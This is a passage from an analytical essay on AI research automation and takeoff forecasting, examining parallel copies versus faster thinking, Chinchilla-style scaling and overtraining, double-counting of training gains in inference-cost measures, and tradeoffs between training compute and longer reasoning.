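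Additional copies help more if exceptional ideas are less rare. For example, if ideas 10 times as valuable are always 100 times as rare, making 100 times as many attempts makes the best idea about 10 times as valuable. In that case, φ stays at 0.5 however many copies there are.

Search also cannot find ideas beyond the model's ability, the limit that Cunningham and Shetty describe in their apple-picking model. *Does AI speed up research?* reports that, as of March 2026, AI agents seemed able to find improvements to frontier algorithms worth about one week of professional work.

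### Thinking faster

A developer can use some runtime gains to make each copy of an AI researcher think faster instead of running more copies. One researcher working ten times as fast can finish ten days of thinking in a day, with each step building on the last, without coordinating with anyone.

In Davidson and Houlden's simple example, extra copies give a speed-up of 2.8 times and faster thinking gives 5.5 times, so copies have a φ of 0.6 relative to speed. If a developer could convert an entire runtime gain into speed, the discount would disappear and the runtime term would again be r_runtime.

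Not all runtime gains make individual researchers faster. Storing parameters in fewer bits can make each researcher think faster, but larger batches only let the chips run more researchers at once. Faster thinking does not shorten experiments. If a researcher spends one day thinking for every day waiting for results, even instant thought would only double the pace.

The AI Futures Model assumes that experiment compute will be the main bottleneck, and Kokotajlo says he wants to examine limits on serial speed more closely. In the August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead roughly allowed for unknown serial bottlenecks. In a quarter of his simulations, he required at least six months between full coding automation and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

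### How experiments could measure φ

Trammell says researchers have barely studied the limits on parallel work. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period matters because a longer project also runs into harder problems, which would make extra agents look less useful than they are. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit can rise.

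That experiment would measure φ and λ together, so separating them would require a second comparison. Suppose ten times as many agents made 1.8 times as much progress in a week, while the original number of agents working ten times as fast made 4 times as much. If both tests used the same compute for experiments, φ relative to speed would be log(1.8) ÷ log(4), or about 0.42.

Another test could compare growing teams of an older model with one copy of a newer model. If the older team stopped gaining on the newer model after a few doublings in size, φ would be low at that scale. Repeating the test with teams of different models would show how much of this limit comes from copies thinking alike. Trammell expects that developers will be able to train AI teams to be more diverse than human ones, which would raise φ.

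Trammell's paper also suggests examining records of past algorithmic improvements to see which ones depended on earlier discoveries. If most were independent, a larger team could have found them in parallel. If they built on one another, extra copies would have saved less time. Both the records and the proposed contests involve problems where researchers can easily measure success, so estimates of φ based on them may be too high for choosing research directions, where judging an idea can take months.

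## What a gain in training efficiency buys

How much a gain in training efficiency adds to the research workforce depends partly on whether the developer uses it to make a cheaper model or a more capable one. The value of each option depends on how language models improve with size and data, which researchers have measured well, and on how much more research a more capable model gets done, which they have hardly measured.

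### Dividing compute between parameters and data

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D). Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws favored very large models with relatively little data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes this to Kaplan's team extrapolating from the early stages of training runs. OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher fit that pattern, with only one or two training tokens per parameter.

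Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models to find which combination of parameters and training tokens gives the lowest loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, at each level of compute. They found that a developer should increase parameters and tokens in roughly equal proportion as compute grows. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

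The equal-proportions rule has held up better than the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other researchers have confirmed the rule, but that a lower ratio works best with higher-quality data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of 10 to 12, with no clear trend as compute increases. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), a re-analysis of two sets of models, finds that the best model size grows with the square root of compute, as the rule implies.

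*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) gives the formula behind the square root. If M is the number of tokens per parameter and C is training compute, then the number of parameters is N = √(C ÷ 6M). For any fixed M, a quarter of the compute trains a model with half the parameters on half the data.

### Two ways to spend a fourfold gain

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. It then makes its training software four times as efficient, and the improvement makes each parameter and each token worth two old ones. It has two main options:

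- **The same ability for less.** A run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP now produces a model as good as the old one, with 50 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. Each generated token takes half as much compute, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers.
- **More ability for the same compute.** A run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP now produces a model as good as one that would previously have needed 4.8 × 10^24. It still has 100 billion parameters, so the developer can run as many researchers as before, and each is better.

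The first option also frees three quarters of the training chips. If the developer had divided its chips evenly between training and running, it could move the freed chips to running and have 3.5 times as many researchers instead of twice as many. The second option is then better for research only if the improvement in quality is worth more than those extra researchers.

Whether the compute needed to run a model halves depends on where the training gain comes from. Davidson and Houlden expect it to halve when the gain comes from making the model smaller, but note that many other improvements raise training and runtime efficiency about equally. They conclude that a fourfold gain in training efficiency should raise runtime efficiency by a factor of two to four.

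Better data can fall outside that range. In the earlier example of a developer that removed duplicate pages from its training text, training became cheaper but the model stayed the same size. The equal-proportions rule gives these results for a fourfold gain:

| Source of the gain | Parameters for the same ability | Parameters for the same training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Each token is worth four old ones | Unchanged | Doubled |
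| Each parameter and each token is worth two | Halved | Unchanged |
| Each parameter is worth four | Quartered | Halved |

With a pure data gain, running costs do not fall, and a developer that uses the gain to get more ability can run only half as many researchers. So in takeoff models that convert training gains into extra copies of an equally able model, the exponent c is 0, 0.5 or 1 in the three rows. Using a single value of c assumes that the mix of improvements is stable.

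Data may be a large part of that mix. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) tries to explain why training a model that matches GPT-2 costs so much less now than in 2019. His rough breakdown attributes a factor of eight to better data and a factor of five to better learning algorithms. He stresses that he wrote the post quickly and is not an expert, but if he is even roughly right, many training gains do little by themselves to reduce running costs.

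The first option is also limited because some improvements work well only in large training runs. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes a review and small experiments by his team at the University of Chicago. Three improvements that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed for a model with 165 million parameters by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the biggest historical gain, reduced compute by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale and much less at small scale. If an improvement reduces compute by a factor of four in a full-sized run but only three in a smaller one, a developer that wants the old ability can cut its compute to a third, rather than a quarter.

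Frontier developers mostly seem to prefer the second option. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that gains in cost efficiency "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models". That describes a company's best model, but the same companies also sell smaller, cheaper models, which affect how many AI researchers a developer could run.

### Training small models for longer

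A developer that expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model on more data than the compute-optimal ratio, which researchers call overtraining.

The loss formula in *Neural Scaling Universality* shows how far this can go. The part of the loss that training can reduce is the sum of two terms, one proportional to 1 ÷ N^(1/3) and the other to 1 ÷ D^(1/3). At the compute-optimal point the two terms are equal. If the developer makes the model k times smaller, the first term grows by a factor of k^(1/3), and the second must fall by as much as the first rose to keep the loss unchanged. The number of tokens must therefore rise by a factor of 1 ÷ (2 − k^(1/3))³.

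| Size compared with compute-optimal | Training tokens | Training compute | Tokens per parameter, starting from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.5 times | 1.2 times | 100 |
| One quarter | 14 times | 3.6 times | 1,100 |
| One fifth | 41 times | 8.2 times | 4,100 |
| One eighth | No amount is enough | | |

Training a model at half the optimal size halves its running costs and takes only about 23 percent more training compute to reach the same loss. Halving the size again multiplies training compute by almost three. At one eighth of the optimal size, the model has too few parameters to reach that loss, however much text it is trained on.

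Developers have gone a long way down this table. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected the parameter and token counts of 257 models. The median number of tokens per parameter was:

- 6,800 for models with fewer than 1 billion parameters
- 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion
- 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion
- 1,640 per active parameter for mixture-of-experts models

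These models were released over several years, and the sample includes only those whose developers published both parameter and training-token counts, which leaves out many leading proprietary models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) say in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that developers still use the Chinchilla results to plan their flagship models and deliberately overtrain the smaller models in each family. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, for example, was trained on about 890 tokens per parameter.

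Roberts and colleagues also find that overtraining helps more when a model makes several attempts at each problem. They compared models with the same training compute and total runtime compute. On a test of predicting missing words, a model with 37 million parameters and about 3,100 tokens per parameter could make 27 attempts, and at least one was right 50 percent of the time. A compute-optimal model with 455 million parameters could make only about two attempts and succeeded 27 percent of the time. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters. Counting any correct attempt as a success also assumes that someone can recognize the right answer.

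Developers already overtrain heavily, so they may have used up much of the easy trade of more training compute for less runtime compute. In the table, the first 3.6-fold increase in training compute makes the model four times smaller (a c of about 1.1), but another 3.6-fold increase makes it only about 1.35 times smaller (a c of about 0.24). A takeoff model that takes its estimate of c from compute-optimal models could therefore set it much too high for a developer whose models are already small for their ability. Better algorithms can still reduce runtime compute for such a developer, because they change how much ability a model gets from each parameter.

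### Counting the same gain twice

Many forecasts measure runtime progress by the least compute or money needed to reach a set benchmark score with any available model. This measure, called fixed-performance inference cost, is convenient because companies publish prices and benchmark scores. But the model that achieves the minimum usually changes from one year to the next, so the measure also reflects progress in training.

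The output function from Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* shows what the measure contains. Let T and I be physical compute for training and running, S training efficiency and R runtime efficiency. Then:

1. Effective training compute is S × T, and effective runtime compute is R × I.
2. Output is proportional to R × I × (S × T)^c.
3. Holding output fixed and solving for I, the runtime compute needed is proportional to 1 ÷ (R × S^c × T^c).

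The measured cost therefore falls by a factor equal to the runtime gain, times the training gain to the power c, times the growth in physical training compute to the power c. The last factor appears whenever developers train small models on more chips. If a takeoff model treats the whole fall as runtime progress and then adds a separate term for training, it counts training gains twice.

The error can be large enough to reverse a forecast. Suppose cumulative research input doubles twice over several years, and c is 1. The last column shows the return to research effort that an analyst would calculate, which is the number of doublings in each quantity divided by the two doublings of research input.

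| Quantity | Change | Doublings | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime efficiency | 1.5 times | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Training efficiency | 2 times | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Physical compute for training small models | 2 times | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fall in fixed-performance inference cost | 6 times | 2.6 | 1.3 |

On fixed chips, only the first two rows belong in the feedback loop. In the view that the two channels multiply, these rows sum to 0.8, below the threshold of 1, so progress fizzles. An analyst who uses the 1.3 for the runtime channel and adds 0.5 for training gets 1.8, well above the threshold. Removing the growth in physical compute but still counting training twice gives 1.3, which also wrongly predicts an explosion.

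There are two ways to avoid this. One is to measure runtime efficiency on a single trained model, for instance by timing it before and after an engineer improves the code that runs it, and then add a separate training term. The other is to correct the fixed-performance cost for physical compute and use it alone, since the corrected figure already equals r_runtime + c × r_training, the quantity compared with 1 in the multiplying view. This is a point in favor of models with a single measure of software, provided they use this one. The measure still doesn't capture new abilities, because a task that no earlier model could do has no earlier cost.

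Tadepalli's efficiency condition also needs the combined figure, because he defines efficiency as research output per unit of runtime compute. He averages estimates from training and from running instead of adding them, which avoids counting gains twice. But the training estimates in his average leave out improvements in running a given model, so they match the combined figure only by coincidence.

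It is hard to tell how much of the measured fall in runtime cost comes from training. Byrnes discusses an estimate that the cost of a given quality of output, after allowing for cheaper hardware, has been falling about threefold a year. He thinks the main cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger, better one. As the best models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, which then reach scores that used to require a bigger model. If he is right, most of the "runtime" progress depends on continued training progress, including the growing physical compute behind the larger models. Byrnes offers this as an explanation that fits the facts, but he does not measure how much of the fall comes from distillation.

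He also describes how hardware growth can be miscounted as software progress. Suppose a developer's training runs use 60 percent of its chips' theoretical speed. The developer buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40 percent until engineers bring it back to 60. The developer might record this recovery as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, while a forecaster separately counts all the new chips at full value. With a fixed stock of chips, the figure would not have dropped, so there would have been no gain to record.

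### How much ability a tenfold gain buys

When a developer uses a gain in training efficiency to build a more capable AI, a takeoff model needs an estimate of how much more research that AI gets done. Researchers can precisely predict only the drop in loss, and nobody has a formula that converts it into better research. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, the reducible part of the loss is proportional to 1 ÷ C^(1/6) for compute-optimal models, so a tenfold increase in effective training compute lowers it by about a third.

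Time horizons are closer to what matters. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a 2025 forum post, links tenfold more training compute to tasks about five times as long in METR's measurements. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the gain attributed to compute may come from the algorithms.

Two trends used in earlier sections give a similar figure. Time horizons have grown about 7-fold a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures imply that effective training compute has grown about 13.5-fold a year. Together, these imply that horizons grow 5.5-fold for each tenfold gain in effective training compute. If, as they suggest, improvements made after the main training run multiply effective compute by another 3 each year, the figure drops to 3.3.

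Even an accurate figure would not settle the effect on research, which also depends on how common long tasks are. By Tadepalli's method, a fivefold longer horizon would automate 88 percent of the remaining human-only work at his central estimate of their frequency, but only 57 percent at the low end of his range.

Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 post for Redwood Research, *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, explains the reasoning behind the previous section's estimate for a millionfold gain. For AI that already matches top human researchers, he guesses that better software worth a tenfold gain in effective compute would give a developer three times as many copies of that AI, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more skilled. In a profession of 2 million people, a gain of 1.2 standard deviations would move someone from about 2,700th best to about 27th.

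His evidence for the skill estimate comes from four comparisons:

| Comparison | Standard deviations per tenfold gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams for people | About 1 | The difference in effective compute is itself an estimate, between 10 and 30 times |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | About 1 | The compute is for reinforcement learning only, and one of the two gaps is a guess |
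| Brain size and IQ in humans | 2 to 6 | It treats brain volume as a stand-in for training compute |
| AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program | 2 to 4 | Greenblatt read the figures off the progress curve of a single training run |

None of these is a measure of research. The exam results alone range from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT to 1.9 on AP calculus, for the same models and the same gain in compute. Greenblatt calls the post more speculative than his usual work and its error bars huge. He also extrapolates from years of progress and gets a similar total of 7.5 standard deviations for a millionfold gain. That agreement is weak support, because the extrapolation assumes that AI takes two years to go from the level of a median AI company employee to that of the best few researchers, and the two years are only an illustration.

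Davidson and Houlden treat each doubling of training efficiency as equivalent to two doublings in the number of copies, which implies larger effects. At that rate, a tenfold gain in training efficiency is equivalent to a hundred times as many copies. Their figure of two lies between the 1.7 that machine-learning experiments suggest and the 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

These estimates can be compared by converting each into how much faster software would improve, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. By Davidson and Houlden's estimate, a hundredfold increase in copies multiplies the pace by 100^0.3, or about 4. With the AI Futures Model's median values, better research taste multiplies it by 1.8. For Greenblatt's figures, the table below applies Davidson and Houlden's discounts to copies and speed. It converts skill using the AI Futures taste scale and Greenblatt's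 suggestion that a median and a top researcher at an AI company are 3 standard deviations apart.

| Estimate | Pace after a tenfold gain | Pace after a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, taste only | 1.8 times | 31 times |
| Greenblatt, converted | 2.6 times | About 300 times |
| Davidson and Houlden | 4 times | About 4,000 times |

Estimates that differ by about a factor of two for one tenfold gain differ by more than a factor of a hundred over six such gains. The millionfold column also extends every estimate far beyond human ability, where there are no researchers to compare with. Greenblatt thinks the returns to extra skill could diminish steeply soon after that point.

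The same estimates disagree on whether a developer with a fourfold training gain would speed up progress more by running extra copies or by training a better model. Running 3.5 times as many copies would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.5 with Davidson and Houlden's discount. A better model would speed it up by a factor of about 1.4 on the AI Futures taste scale, or about 2.3 at Davidson and Houlden's exchange rate. To find out which estimate for the better model is closer, researchers could train a series of models with one recipe and different amounts of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues did to study loss, and compare how much each model contributes to the same research project.

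## Spending runtime compute on longer reasoning

A developer that halves the compute needed for each token can let each copy of its model generate twice as many tokens before answering, instead of running more copies. The gain in runtime efficiency then raises the quality of each copy's research, so how much the runtime channel adds to the feedback loop depends on how much a model's work improves when it reasons for longer.

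### How a model uses extra compute on one problem

The simplest method is chain of thought, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step runs the network again with the earlier steps as input, so the model can break a problem down and catch its own mistakes. Since late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to do this at length using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a similar model without this training would need about ten times the training compute to match them on some science and mathematics tests.

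With repeated sampling, the model produces many independent answers and a verifier picks the best. The verifier may be a set of automatic tests, a proof checker or a second model trained to score answers. If the verifier can score each step, the system can also search, dropping weak lines of reasoning early and spending its compute on promising ones.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on 500 competition mathematics problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. On easy problems, the model did best by revising one answer repeatedly, since its first attempt was usually close. On hard problems, it did best with a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts, because its first approach might have been wrong. When the method was matched to the difficulty, 64 attempts gave the same accuracy as 256 attempts with plain repeated sampling.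 However, the researchers judged difficulty from 2,048 attempts at each problem and left that compute out of the comparison.

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, later tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and also found that no method was always best. The best one depended on the model, the problem and the compute budget, but with the right method, performance kept rising with compute.

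### How much reasoning replaces a tenfold increase in training

The board-game figure behind one of the earlier estimates of c, the conversion exponent, comes from Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex with AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns by playing against itself and looks ahead with a tree search, and varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes per move. The 15-fold saving in search compute for each tenfold increase in training compute held until the search was down to a single node. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training. He suggests that search can replace training because it has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

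For language models, Villalobos and his co-author David Atkinson found that reasoning can replace far more training than usual on tasks where a program can easily check answers and failures do no harm. On these tasks, they expected a millionfold increase in runtime compute to replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. They thought few economically important tasks were like this. Such tasks may be more common in AI research, since a developer can quickly test whether a change makes existing code run faster.

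Small models can gain a great deal from extra attempts. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that, with a well-chosen method, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on 500 mathematics problems. The result depended heavily on the verifier and on the difficulty of the problems. Competition problems also have definite answers, which a small model can sometimes reach by luck.

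The advantage also fades as the budget grows. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that drawing many samples from a small model is the best use of a low budget, but the small model's error rate levels off with more compute and larger models do better. In its fitted formula, compute per problem is proportional to the best model size raised to the power 1.19. By this formula, a developer with ten times the compute per problem should use a model about seven times as large and generate only about 1.4 times as many tokens.

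How heavily a developer uses the model matters too. Snell and colleagues compared their small model with one about 14 times as large, giving both the same total compute for training and running. The larger model costs 14 times as much to train and 14 times as much for each token. If the developer will generate few tokens, most of the saving from the small model is in training, and that saving pays for a lot of reasoning:

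| Tokens generated in use, relative to training tokens | Extra reasoning the small model can afford |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems or under light use, and the large one did better on hard problems or under heavy use. Extra reasoning helped very little on the hardest problems. An automated research workforce would use its model very heavily. At Chan and colleagues' estimate of 10 trillion tokens a day, a developer whose model trained on 10 trillion tokens would reach the bottom row in about three weeks. Snell and colleagues' results would then favor spending compute on training, at least for the hard problems that limit progress.

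Their model is old, but measurements on recent reasoning models give an exchange rate similar to the one from Hex. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Ruiloba Portilla finds that models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach a score of 70 percent, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. He puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but those counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude.

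The saving in compute is smaller than the saving in tokens, however, if the models with more training are also larger, because each of their tokens uses more compute. Under the equal-proportions rule, ten times the training compute means about 3.2 times as many parameters, so a 14-fold saving in tokens is only a 4.5-fold saving in compute, and c is about 0.66. Developers who put more of the extra compute into data would see a larger saving.

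| Evidence | Reasoning replaced by ten times as much training | Implied c |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 15 times | 1.18 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, cheaply checked tasks | 100 times | 2 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, counting tokens | 14 times | 1.16 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, if the models are 3.2 times as large | 4.5 times | 0.66 |

A single average also hides large differences between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model had nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score rose about five times as much with each extra token as the smaller model's did. On tau2-bench, a test of AI agents, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because it was already capable of doing the tasks.

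More training can make longer reasoning more valuable as well as less necessary. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that errors fall faster with repeated attempts when the system has had more training. In that case, a developer with a fixed budget should spend more on training than a constant exchange rate between training and runtime compute would suggest, until further training stops improving the returns to extra attempts.

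*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects economic growth, explicitly includes the tradeoff between training and reasoning. Extra reasoning lets AI automate tasks that it couldn't with its training compute alone, but automating those tasks on a large scale takes a lot of runtime compute. In a takeoff model built this way, AI could be capable of a research task long before the developer could afford to run many copies on it.

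### More copies or longer reasoning

How a developer should divide its runtime compute depends on how much more research a copy does when it reasons for longer. These exchange rates measure only how much reasoning a training gain replaces, so they don't settle the division.

Suppose the developer has B units of runtime compute and divides them among N copies that each use t units, so N × t = B. One unit is the least that a copy needs to do the work at all. Research labor is then:

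E = N^φ × q(t)

Here q(t) is the quality of a copy's work, and φ is the discount applied earlier to the number of copies. The best division depends on the shape of q.

If quality rises as a power of t, so that q = t^γ, replacing N with B ÷ t gives E = B^φ × t^(γ−φ). When γ is greater than φ, output rises with t, so the developer gets the most output by running as few copies as possible and letting each reason for as long as possible. When γ is smaller than φ, output is highest with as many copies as possible, each doing the least reasoning.

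**If quality rises only with the logarithm of t**, say q = 1 + log₁₀(t), each tenfold increase in reasoning adds the same amount of quality. The best amount of reasoning per copy is then the t at which q equals 0.434 ÷ φ. If φ is above 0.434, that t is below one unit, and the developer should give every copy the minimum. The best t doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so once the developer has reached it, all further compute should go to more copies.

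For example, let B be 1 million units and φ be 0.1, roughly what the AI Futures Model implies for a very large workforce. In the power case, let γ be one third, so eight times as much reasoning doubles quality.

| Division of the budget | Output if quality rises as a power | Output if quality rises as a logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million copies, 1 unit each | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 copies, 1,000 units each | 20 | 8 |
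| 1 copy, 1 million units | 100 | 7 |

In the logarithmic case, the optimum is about 450 copies with 2,200 units each, barely better than the middle row. If φ were 0.5, a million copies with minimal reasoning would be best in both cases, because longer reasoning is valuable mainly when extra copies add little.

The two shapes have different effects on the explosion condition, φ × r_runtime + c × r_training > 1. Suppose runtime efficiency rises 100-fold:

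- In the power case, the developer gives all the new compute to reasoning, and output rises by a factor of 100^(1/3), or 4.6. The larger of φ and γ therefore multiplies r_runtime.
- In the logarithmic case, the developer runs 100 times as many copies with the same reasoning as before, and output rises by a factor of 100^0.1, or 1.6. The multiplier is still φ. Reasoning roughly doubled output compared with a million minimal copies, but it did so only once.

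In the previous example, r_runtime was 1.2, r_training was 0.8 and c was 1. With φ at 0.1, the sum was 0.92 and progress fizzled. Power-law returns to reasoning raise the runtime term from 0.12 to 0.4 and the sum to 1.2, which is enough for an explosion. Logarithmic returns leave the sum at 0.92, so progress still fizzles.

Benchmark scores mostly seem to rise with the logarithm of runtime compute, or more slowly. In OpenAI's results for o1, its first reasoning model, using 100 times as much runtime compute raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20 to 80 percent, and the rise was roughly a straight line with compute on a logarithmic scale. Ruiloba Portilla finds diminishing returns to extra tokens in every half-year of releases he examined. However, scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so they have to flatten near the top even if the value of better reasoning keeps growing.

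The point where longer reasoning stops helping has also been moving. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute per task as the company's smallest earlier reasoning model. For agents, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares the point where performance levels off with the token budgets that published tests usually allow. It concludes that low-budget tests can miss abilities that appear only with more compute, and may miss more as models advance. If better training keeps increasing how much reasoning is useful, runtime gains can keep improving quality for longer, but the runtime channel then depends on continued progress in training.

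A real developer would vary the budget between copies. Forethought points out that it could spend 1,000 times the usual compute on a difficult mathematical question and almost nothing extra on routine code. If the 1 percent of decisions that matter most received 100 times as much reasoning, total compute would about double. For research, that could be worthwhile even with logarithmic returns, because one choice of direction affects months of later work. Training doesn't allow this kind of targeting, since a larger model uses more compute on easy and hard tasks alike.

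### Using longer reasoning to train the next model

Runtime efficiency can also improve training directly. A developer can let a model reason at length, keep the best results and train a new model to produce them with less reasoning. Repeating the cycle is called iterated distillation and amplification.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. In each round, two copies of the current network played 25,000 games, using thousands of calls to the network to search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected. The new network played better without search than the old one, and better still with search, so the next round started with stronger play.

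Ord (2025) suggests in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a similar cycle for language models could shorten the time to highly capable AI. In Go, the final score shows who won, but most research has no such clear result. A language model can check proofs and programs in a comparable way, but training on unchecked reasoning about research directions might teach the next model its predecessor's mistakes.

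Even without a full cycle, reinforcement learning requires the model to generate many attempts. Ord cites a report that xAI, in developing Grok 4, used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, the main stage of learning from text. If generating attempts took all the reinforcement learning compute, doubling runtime efficiency would cut total training compute by a quarter. The explosion condition leaves out this contribution because it treats the two efficiencies as separate. An analyst who measured only the fall in training compute would attribute the gain to training research, although it came from work on runtime efficiency.

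### Would the first human-level systems be few and expensive?

Ord argues that longer reasoning could prevent a huge automated workforce from appearing as soon as AI can do research. If developers reach a given ability by multiplying runtime compute by 100 instead of training a better model, the same chips can run only 1 percent as many copies. Chan and colleagues' central estimate of 20 million automated researchers would drop to 200,000, and the low end of their range would drop from 2 million to 20,000.

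The first human-level systems might even cost more than the people they could replace. A company could then demonstrate such a system, and safety researchers could study it, before it had much effect on the economy. The developer would also find it harder to start a cycle in which profits from cheap AI labor pay for more chips. Ord adds that the loss could mean slower copies rather than fewer. By Davidson and Houlden's estimates, slower copies would reduce progress more than fewer copies would.

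Ord's paper *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* gives further reason to expect this outcome. It finds that OpenAI's reasoning models typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times as much reasoning. Developers could afford such increases while they were spending very little on reinforcement learning, but soon will not be able to. Ord concludes that most further gains from this kind of training will require longer reasoning, which makes each use of the model cost more.

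He also looks at prices. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, uses a METR chart showing how the time horizon of several 2025 models rose with the amount spent on each task. He divides the cost by the length of task, measured in human working time, to get an hourly rate. Each model has a "sweet spot" where this rate is lowest:

| | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|
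| Grok 4 at its sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 where its performance levels off | $13 |
| o3 at its sweet spot | $40 |
| GPT-5 on tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 on tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 at its full time horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human software engineer | $120 |

Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord calls the evidence moderate and lists several weaknesses, including the small number of models and METR's use of o1's prices to estimate costs for other OpenAI models. His method may also exaggerate costs near the limit of a model's ability. It divides a spending cap that applied to every task by the length of a task the model completes half the time, but many runs would finish without reaching the cap.

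Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that new abilities can be expensive at first but do not stay expensive. On FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Token use fell about 9-fold, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall 5 to 10 times a year. It illustrates the faster rate with a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it, $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

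Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure for reinforcement learning. Ord read it from OpenAI charts with the numbers removed from the compute axis, and better algorithms can make the returns much steeper. In one published comparison, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, although at much smaller scales than o1 and o3.

These positions are more compatible than they look, because Ord's argument concerns the size of the workforce on the day AI first reaches human level, while Epoch AI's concerns how quickly it grows afterwards. If longer reasoning made the first automated researchers 100 times as expensive, falling costs would offset the increase in two years at a tenfold annual decline, or in almost three at a fivefold decline. Both delays are longer than the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' example.

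The delay could be longer on a fixed stock of chips, because part of the historical decline in cost comes from cheaper hardware and from training small models on more compute. Epoch AI also warns that very small models may never be good general agents, and that cheap models trained to imitate larger ones do better on benchmarks than in other work. But automated researchers could work on lowering the cost, and even 200,000 of them would be about 20 times the staff of the frontier AI companies.

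### Longer tasks or more effort per task

Rising spending per task does not by itself support Ord's argument. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates two reasons why an AI system might use more compute:

- The task is longer. A person would also need more time and money to do it, so the AI's cost as a share of the human cost stays the same.
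- The AI is using more compute relative to what a person would cost on the same task, in order to succeed at something it would otherwise fail.

Greenblatt reserves the term "inference scaling" for the second reason, because a developer can keep raising spending as a share of human cost only until AI costs more than people. Completing longer tasks at a constant share of human cost has no such limit.

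Longer reasoning changes the number of automated researchers only if it raises the number of tokens used per researcher-day. Chan and colleagues allow 500,000 tokens for a researcher-day. If an AI system uses 2.5 million tokens on a project that would take a person five days, it still uses 500,000 per researcher-day, and the workforce remains at 20 million. If it needs 25 million tokens for the same project, the workforce falls to 2 million.

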